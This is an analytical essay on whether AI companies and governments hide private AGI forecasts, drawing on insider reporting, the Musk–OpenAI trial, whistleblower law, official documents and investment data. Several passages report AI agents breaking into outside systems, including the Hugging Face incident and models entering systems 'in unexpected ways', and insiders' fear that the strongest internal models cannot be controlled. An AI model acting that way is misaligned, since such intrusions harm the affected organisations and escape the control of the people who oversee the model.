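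The political plan was much less public than the expectation of disaster. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), a commentary on a site that reposts other people's articles, describes the wish to shape later laws as the most revealing part of the story. The companies might well gain from keeping that quiet, since lawmakers would be warier of an adviser who had prepared for their anger. But silence about a lobbying plan doesn't show that anyone hid a forecast.

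Other outlets made the story more dramatic. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* suggests the companies were planning together, which Curi did not report. Digital Trends blamed "rogue AI agents" for attacks on two South Korean banks, but Curi had described a human hacker who allegedly used AI tools.

### November: fear of unreleased models

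Mills based her 24 November report on more than two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that researchers had found no technical way to control them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Neither company disputed this in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when doing so cost it money. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

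With so many sources, Mills is unlikely to have been misled by one disgruntled employee. It is harder to know how widespread the fear is, because the two companies employ thousands of people and the most worried are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter. The headline also went further than the article. It called the models "too powerful to ever release", but insiders in the article disagreed about whether the problem could be solved.

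An unreleased model is not by itself a sign of fear. When Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August, it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Mills's sources described something more serious, but they were describing present capabilities and dangers. Her article doesn't report when any insider expects AGI, so it can't show that insiders privately expect it sooner than they say in public.

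Insiders may also expect faster change than outsiders because they use stronger models and use them more heavily. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, calculates that one research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours. That is about ten times what a customer could get in the same time from a $200-a-month plan, which runs a weaker model. Parekh also suggests that, without government action, insiders' worries may be the next best way to slow the industry. If some of Mills's sources want a slowdown, they have a reason to stress the danger.

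Sworn public testimony would make these accounts easier to assess. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said in response to Mills's report that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees.

### A named witness

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher, Marks, as saying "the more senior the employee, the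 more concerned they are."

Coxon's statement is the most direct support so far for the claim that insiders say milder things in public than in private, which is the weakest premise of the concealment argument. He also had little financial reason to exaggerate Anthropic's power. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have started to own his shares. However, he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

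But Coxon's post didn't name or quote the executives, so nobody can compare their private remarks with what they told reporters. Years earlier, Amodei had publicly put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. An executive who gives a figure like that calmly in an interview and sounds frightened over lunch may believe the same thing both times. Coxon also described fear of what AI might do, which only indirectly indicates when the executives expect it. Still, the phrase "to sound sensible" implies that the executives chose their words deliberately, which few other witnesses have claimed to see.

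### What a hostile lawsuit found

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He claimed they had taken his money for a nonprofit and then turned the nonprofit into a business. The Standard's *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle* reports that the case made thousands of pages of internal documents public. The trial lasted three weeks (Mint, *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup*), and the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

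Musk's lawyers had a reason to look for secret beliefs about AGI at OpenAI. In his first complaint, Musk argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and that OpenAI therefore had no right to license it to Microsoft.

The clearest private timeline in the published files is in an email that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, sent to Musk and Brockman in July 2017. He wrote that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. On those assumptions, AGI could have arrived between 2023 and 2025. In public, OpenAI gave no date, and its April 2018 charter said the timeline to AGI was uncertain.

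This looks like the kind of gap that the concealment view predicts. However, the two statements are nine months apart, and Sutskever was describing how soon AGI might come if things went well, so he may still have been uncertain. He was also arguing for expensive hardware to one of OpenAI's main funders. The forecast turned out to be wrong, so if OpenAI had published it in 2017, people who believed it would have expected AGI too soon.

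Another exhibit, by contrast, shows private doubt about rapid progress. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes an email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". In public, Microsoft presented its first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, as a step towards AGI. The contrast is weak evidence that Microsoft exaggerated, because one executive's doubts are not a company forecast and the announcement didn't promise AGI by any date.

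The files show clearer gaps on other subjects. OpenAI launched in December 2015 promising to encourage its researchers to publish. Less than a month later, Sutskever wrote privately that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote the title's question in his journal days after telling Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip a safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth.

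These examples make it easier to believe that what OpenAI's leaders say about AGI might also differ from what they think. But a motivated opponent went through the files, and the best-known exhibits contain no hidden forecast that would have changed the public debate. This is some evidence against concealment in OpenAI's early years. It is much weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026, because the case was mainly about older events and the lawyers were looking for broken promises about the nonprofit.

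### AGI as a sum of money

The dispute over Microsoft's licence shows how misleading the word "AGI" can be in a private document. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the contract needed a test that lawyers could apply. According to press reports from December 2024, the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors.

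By this test, a machine that could do every human job would not be AGI if it were sold at cost, but a much more limited product with enough paying customers would be. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time, so its finance staff could have written in January 2025 that "AGI" was at least five years away, in the same week that Altman publicly said the company knew how to build it "as we have traditionally understood it". If such a memo leaked, it would look like proof of exaggeration, although the two statements would be using different definitions of AGI.

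The definition also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it, so neither company's view could be trusted on its own. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

### How companies keep employees quiet

Until May 2024, departing employees who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreement. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause on taking back shares.

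The change lets us compare what people said before and after it. Several former employees have since criticised the company in detail, including Saunders in the Senate, but none has revealed an official OpenAI forecast of much faster progress than the company predicted publicly. This is only modest evidence against concealment, because former staff must still keep confidential information secret.

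In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to support open criticism, as long as trade secrets are protected
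- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signatories said that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared involved conduct that was still legal. They complained that companies withheld information about their systems' capabilities, safeguards and level of risk. They did not ask for forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

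Employees can also lose their jobs for talking. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information, which broke the story, could not establish what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

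In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said that when he asked OpenAI which part of the document was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. If he is right, the company treated an AGI date as a secret and used it to justify firing him. But this is his own account of a dispute in which he has an interest. He also said he hadn't considered the date sensitive, because Altman said such things publicly all the time. The same month, he published a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. OpenAI may therefore have objected more to an employee sharing an internal planning assumption than to the public hearing the date.

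OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. According to Free Press Journal, the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted chat app. The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about the design of GPT-6 Astra. The three denied being the source of that article, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

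Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes they were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". OpenAI denied this. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

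Either way, the case will probably make other employees more careful. The researchers were accused of sharing designs, which could plausibly be trade secrets, but a colleague who wants to tell METR about an internal forecast may not know whether that counts as sensitive too. METR and similar organisations also face limits. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), published on 13 October, relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

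### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law protecting AI whistleblowers. It bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

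The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an economist at OpenAI who saw a suppressed forecast of job losses would probably not qualify. It also doesn't cover conversations with reporters, so it would not protect Mills's sources for talking to her.

SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also regularly give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request.

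New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It has no whistleblower protection of its own.

In the European Union, companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

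The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who tell Congress, regulators or their employer about a breach of federal law or a failure to deal with a substantial danger, and companies could not make them waive that protection. The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and it faces the same January deadline as the bill on AI layoffs. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) noted in September that the country had no mandatory national framework for AI companies, only a voluntary one that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models.

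These laws mostly cover incidents and risks. An engineer who told California's attorney general only that her bosses expected AGI in 2027 would have reported neither a danger nor a breach. She would have a better case if the company had predicted that its next model could help someone build a biological weapon and left that out of its risk summary. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would include many honest disagreements about the future.

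The European code is the exception, because signatories must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. These estimates are close to the evidence that could settle the dispute about private forecasts, because the companies themselves make them in writing and include dates. But the companies send them to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary at most, and the estimates cover dangerous capabilities, not AGI or jobs.

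US securities law also protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled its shareholders, which could include publishing a forecast that its leaders did not believe. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in the autumn.

### How quickly companies disclosed incidents

Incidents are easier to date than expectations, so they offer a rough test of how quickly companies share bad news. The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from press coverage and OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and those for Anthropic's breaches come from Anadolu Agency and Freedom Bunker.

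| Incident in 2026 | Company knew | Authorities told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | Unclear | Late July |
| Three organisations, from April (Anthropic) | Late July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Australian Medicare records (OpenAI) | Unclear | Unclear | By mid-October |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September (OpenAI) | By 25 September | Unclear | By 25 September |

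Where the dates are known, the companies told the public within days of finding out, and the longer delays came before they knew. Anthropic apparently learned in late July, when Irregular, a contractor that ran its tests, notified it of breaches that had begun in April. According to Freedom Bunker, Irregular notified OpenAI, Google and Meta at about the same time, but the four companies' disclosures were spread over seven weeks. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been broken into, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

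It is much harder to establish when the authorities were told, partly because reports to California are confidential. SB 53 may not have required some incidents to be reported, since its reporting duty mostly covers events that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm.

Governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving unauthorised access tied to its systems. According to The Western Journal, OpenAI's Jason Kwon indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably never have known about the Medicare case if the company had not told them.

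## What governments expect, and what they have published

A government may have its own view of where AI is heading even if it learns of a break-in only because the company reports it. It might expect rapid change and hide this, or it might have said so in documents that few people read. It might also have no settled expectation, and so have little to hide besides its uncertainty.

### Sullivan's question mark

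Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington on 24 October 2024 that he had spent four years asking scientists, company heads and campaigners what would come next in AI (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). Some thought AI's abilities would keep growing exponentially and build on themselves, perhaps "well within this decade". Others thought progress had stalled or soon would, and that putting existing systems to use would matter most for the foreseeable future.

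Sullivan called the degree of uncertainty "unprecedented" and said the government had to prepare for the entire range of possibilities in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. Anyone who read the transcript in 2024 could therefore have known that the president's security adviser was planning for self-accelerating AI before 2030, among other cases.

He raised the subject again in January 2025, at one of the administration's last press briefings. Asked to name the greatest threat facing the next administration, he named the speed at which AI would transform the world, rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

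That summer, after leaving office, he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that powerful AI within a couple of years was "a distinct possibility" and that he had treated it as one in government. He did not think it was certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He had read Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario, sent it to many people and phoned some of them to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others found it less so.

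All these statements were public, so they can't show what Sullivan said in classified meetings. But he had less reason to soften his views after leaving office, and they had barely changed. Buchanan, who had advised the same president, sounded more certain than Sullivan that extraordinarily capable systems were coming within a couple of years. If the Biden White House had an agreed forecast, at least one of them was not repeating it.

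People can also agree on a phrase like "distinct possibility" while having different odds in mind. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. American analysts now use a standard scale on which "unlikely" means 20–45% and "likely" means 55–80%, but it doesn't include "distinct possibility". Sullivan might have meant 15% or 50%, and preparing for every scenario would make sense either way.

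### The American documents

Sullivan gave his speech to present a memorandum that Biden had just signed. The policy section of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains neither a date nor the term AGI. Its only passage on the future begins "Predicting technological change with certainty is impossible", then says that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating" and that AI "may continue" to become more powerful and general. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), describes the memorandum's basic premise as a belief that frontier AI would matter greatly for national security "in the near future". Someone who thought AGI was fifty years away could have agreed with that forecast.

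Biden's orders to the agencies were more specific, with deadlines of 30 to 540 days for work on hiring, purchasing and testing. The AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, had 180 days to seek early tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It had to examine, among other things, whether a model could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities. Officials were therefore looking for an early form of AI building AI in 2024, but that doesn't show they expected to find it.

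The memorandum also has an annex that Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described as still classified. The public text mentions only that the annex covers further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. According to a news report carried by SpaceDaily, officials said the annex was mainly about threats from adversaries. It could contain a forecast of AGI, but the existence of a classified annex is hardly evidence that officials had one, because they would classify a list of Chinese hacking units just as readily.

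The classified tests are more likely to have produced something the public doesn't know. Biden told the Safety Institute to report its findings to him at least once a year, and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear risks. He also told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. None of these orders required publication. Some officials would therefore learn more than the public about what the latest models could do, but that may not have led them to predict a date for AGI.

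A month after the memorandum, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, went much further and recommended an effort to develop AGI before China could, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. InformationWeek's *The New Cold War* reported that the commission wanted the government to fund private companies and work with them.

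The recommendation doesn't say when the commissioners expected AGI. They evidently thought it was possible and worth a race, but that doesn't show they expected it soon, since the Manhattan Project itself began before anyone had produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Whatever the commissioners expected, they publicly recommended a very ambitious policy in response.

Congress later created something far smaller, a steering committee at the Pentagon. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". A version became law that December as section 1535 of the annual defence authorisation act, with the committee renamed the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The law's text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures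 Steering Committee")* (2025), still mentions AGI repeatedly.

Congress required the defence secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members must meet at least every three months and write a policy for AI systems "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". They must also assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI and analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of AI "across multiple time horizons", which Lawfare describes as a duty to forecast AI development. Congress did not give a forecast or define AGI.

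The Pentagon must report its forecast to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The report may also have a classified annex. Congress presumably ordered the forecast because it had not seen one that satisfied it, although it may also want to make an existing one public. Readers of the unclassified part could see whether the military's most senior officials can agree on even a rough range of dates.

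American intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and said it aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, according to their annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. The 2030 date refers to China's ambition, which it could achieve whether or not anyone had built AGI by then.

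### When "super intelligence" means AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, on websites and in documents that aren't laws. The order made American documents harder to interpret. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon's AI office has changed its name accordingly and its existing programmes will continue. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

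If a memo leaked in 2027 in which an official predicted "superintelligence" in every federal agency by Christmas, she might only mean that agencies would get ordinary AI tools, such as a chatbot for the payroll office. An official who expected machines far more capable than the best humans would have to describe them another way to be understood.

Trump's remarks about the future don't reveal a timeline either. When he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, he said that many people believe AI will affect humanity more than the industrial revolution did, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). An effect that large would make it transformative AI, but he attributed the belief to others. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November he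 called the technology "almost completely good" and said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it. A president might say this because he expected AI to far surpass people within two years and wanted America to get there first, or because he expected slightly better chatbots and saw no need for rules.

The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six companies in September concerns controls on their models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December and set deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January. One purpose of the controls is to stop models entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", as models had already done in the summer's break-ins. Those break-ins are enough to explain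 the urgency that the deadlines suggest.

At the same meeting, officials repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The government had a settled view on that question and published it, though the statement did not include the evidence. Neither the memorandum nor the reported terms of the accord include a similar assessment of AGI.

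The Super Intelligence Force is still collecting information. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it in October, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the Force had adopted its charter. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that members decided at the first meeting to commission a report on AI's dangers from the president's science advisers, and planned a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. Commissioning such a report is a more natural step for officials who don't yet know what to think, though officials with a settled private view might also do it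 to win support for that view.

Treasury Secretary Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" in early October but conceded that the government must "prepare for every occasion", according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Sullivan, from the other party, had said much the same two years earlier, though in a different tone. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that Bessent also wanted AI companies to take responsibility for the risks they create and planned to propose an incident warning system to China.

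That proposal became part of the US-China dialogue on superintelligence. Before the November summit, Bessent said the talks should help the two countries avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Governments can therefore agree on important things about AI without putting them in a written public statement, although Bessent soon disclosed this agreement on television.

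### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain published an intelligence assessment of AI in October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called publishing it highly unusual. The assessment covered the period to 2025 and judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones. In a longer paper, the government said there was too little evidence to rule out that a future system could threaten humanity's existence, but that many experts considered this very unlikely. Sunak said in a public speech that people might, in the most extreme cases, lose control of a superintelligence, but that this was not something to lose sleep over.

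The Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030, ranging from extremely capable AI to AI that disappoints. It offered them for planning and did not claim to know which would come true. Sullivan took the same approach a year later.

The UK's AI Security Institute measures what existing models can do and publishes some of its results. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling about every eight months. Readers can extend that trend themselves, but they would have to decide what it implies for work other than hacking.

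In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security agency, said in a public speech that the agency was considering future risks from autonomous AI systems that might escape human control. He said he wasn't forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential for harm. He gave no timeline. Security agencies have some of the strongest incentives to say nothing, so his speech is slight evidence against a policy of silence in Britain.

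In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that when governments negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. She was arguing that the next budget needed to be flexible because nobody could predict where innovation would lead.

Dozens of scientists later asked her to retract the statement. Someone had asked the Commission for its evidence under the EU's rules on access to documents. According to the scientists, the Commission's answer relied on statements by the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. This fits Marcus's suspicion that officials get their timelines from the companies. The request could have uncovered a secret official forecast, but it turned up a public one that the Commission had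 largely borrowed.

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. In August 2025 it called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are instructions to officials and companies about adopting the technology, and China could meet them without AGI. They don't show what Xi or his colleagues expect in private.

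Foreign governments can't easily fill that gap by studying Chinese technology. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China has models the public can't use, so outsiders have limited knowledge of their abilities. An American official who says China is racing to AGI may have secret evidence, or may be guessing from published plans that don't establish such a race.

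### The case that governments have no settled view

Some officials have publicly rejected the idea that AGI is close. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had effectively been proven wrong. Five months earlier, Buchanan, who had served in the previous administration, had told Klein's listeners to expect something like AGI, quite possibly during Trump's term.

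Sacks and Krishnan opposed strict regulation, so they had a reason to play down AGI whatever they believed. But officials' behaviour also fits the absence of an agreed forecast. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon office responsible for using AI responsibly. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) summarises its findings:

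- In February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.
- By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy were still incomplete.
- The council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

Pentagon officials told the auditors that other priorities had got in the way, and that they were unlikely to hire more people during a reorganisation. If the Pentagon's leaders had expected AGI by 2028 and worried about controlling it, they would surely have hired seven more people. But they might also have left the posts empty if they expected AGI and cared mainly about getting it first, and the Pentagon was following a strategy to accelerate AI.

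Officials also had little experience with the technology. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he used AI tools much less in office than afterwards, even though he worked on AI policy every day. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had heard that White House staff ran research queries on their own computers at home because they had no chatbot at work. Sullivan agreed there was a disconnect, and blamed legal obstacles to using AI with classified material and the slow culture of government.

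The best argument for this view is that a settled expectation would require somebody to define AGI, estimate when it will arrive and persuade other departments to accept the estimate. In the United States, the result would then have to survive a change of president. Congress asked the Pentagon to analyse the path to AGI but did not define the term, and by the autumn of 2026 Trump had ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" before the government had a legal definition of it.

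A government with no settled forecast can still have alarming expectations. Suppose ministers privately agree that AI has a 25% chance of transforming society by 2030. They could truthfully say that nobody knows, and most voters would find this reassuring. Yet many of those voters would be startled by the figure, because people insure their homes against far less likely disasters. Sullivan had doubts about the date, but he ranked the possibility of powerful AI with the most urgent national security issues.

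Sullivan argued that nobody should write very detailed rules while the direction of the technology was so uncertain. That may well be right, but an official who privately expected rapid change and didn't want to regulate could make the same argument. Only internal documents could show whether an official making it was really uncertain.

The published evidence better fits a US government that has no settled view than one that is hiding a forecast. Officials from both parties have planned for a wide range of futures, and individuals have publicly disagreed about which one is likely. Officials did disclose the possibility of rapid change, but in documents that few people read. Britain's government papers also combine open warnings with uncertainty. In the EU, von der Leyen plainly stated an expectation, but her evidence makes it doubtful that the Commission had formed it independently.

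### Behind closed doors

Private briefings of legislators could still contain franker forecasts. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held closed forums on AI with company heads, researchers and campaigners. Senator Hawley objected to the secrecy and stayed away from the first one. But participants talked to reporters as they left. Musk said there was a small chance that AI would kill everybody, and Schumer said everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI. His office published many of the participants' written statements.

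Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, briefed members of Congress behind closed doors in September 2026. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and has often said publicly that AI has a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity. The briefing is evidence of which warnings lawmakers have heard, but it can't show what the government expects, because Hinton doesn't work for it. OpenAI's closed-door briefing in January 2025 revealed less than rumours had suggested.

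Privacy can still matter when a briefing includes a demonstration. Sullivan said that seeing a language model at work had affected him in a way a description could not. But he doubted demonstrations would be enough to move Congress, which in his experience usually reacts to real events, such as a catastrophe or a run of job losses. In the summer of 2025, he thought most members lacked the necessary urgency. If he was right, most of them weren't hiding an expectation of rapid change because they didn't have one, and the official who told Soares over dinner that he feared superintelligence within as little as three years was an exception.

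### What secrecy rules would hide in any case

Outsiders who look for a government forecast will run into rules that protect many kinds of document. The main ones are as follows.

| Rule | What it can hide | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| US classification | Scientific and technological matters that affect national security, intelligence sources, foreign governments' information | Up to 25 years, with exceptions |
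| US freedom of information, exemption for deliberation | Drafts and advice that officials wrote before a decision | 25 years |
| US freedom of information, exemption for business secrets | Forecasts and test results that companies gave in confidence | No fixed limit |
| US presidential records law | White House papers, including those of the National Security Council | 5 years after the president leaves, and up to 12 for some |
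| UK freedom of information | Policy advice, unless the public interest favours release, and material from the intelligence agencies | About 20 years for policy advice, often longer for intelligence |

Most requests for papers from the Biden White House will therefore have to wait until January 2030. The annex to the 2024 memorandum could stay classified until the end of 2049, or longer if an exception applies. The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, so nobody can use it to obtain a senator's notes from a briefing.

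American officials may not classify a document merely to avoid embarrassment. An official who classified a forecast of AGI because it would frighten voters would break that rule. But she could often find a lawful reason, for example that the forecast relies on intercepted Chinese messages or reveals which capabilities the Pentagon wants most. Agencies can also refuse to say whether a document exists when the answer would reveal a secret.

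The rules would block the release of a forecast of AGI by 2028, a memo that dismissed the idea, and the minutes of a meeting where nobody could agree. A refused request is therefore almost no evidence for any of the three readings. Officials redact routine material too, though people who suspect concealment sometimes treat redactions in a released document as a sign of what they cover.

Governments have a harder time hiding the financial consequences of a belief. A finance ministry that secretly expected mass job losses would have to either lower its published tax forecast and explain why, or borrow money based on figures it thought were wrong.

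## Investment, prospectuses and market prices as signs of belief

A company's investments are also evidence of what it believes. Predicting rapid change is free, but a company that expects it has to order chips and power years ahead, and loses money if it is wrong. Individuals can also give up money for their beliefs. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement, which is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he wrote.

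### What Anthropic's spending shows

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It must pay $70.7 billion of this by the end of September 2027, and some payments run until 2045. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion "regardless of actual usage".

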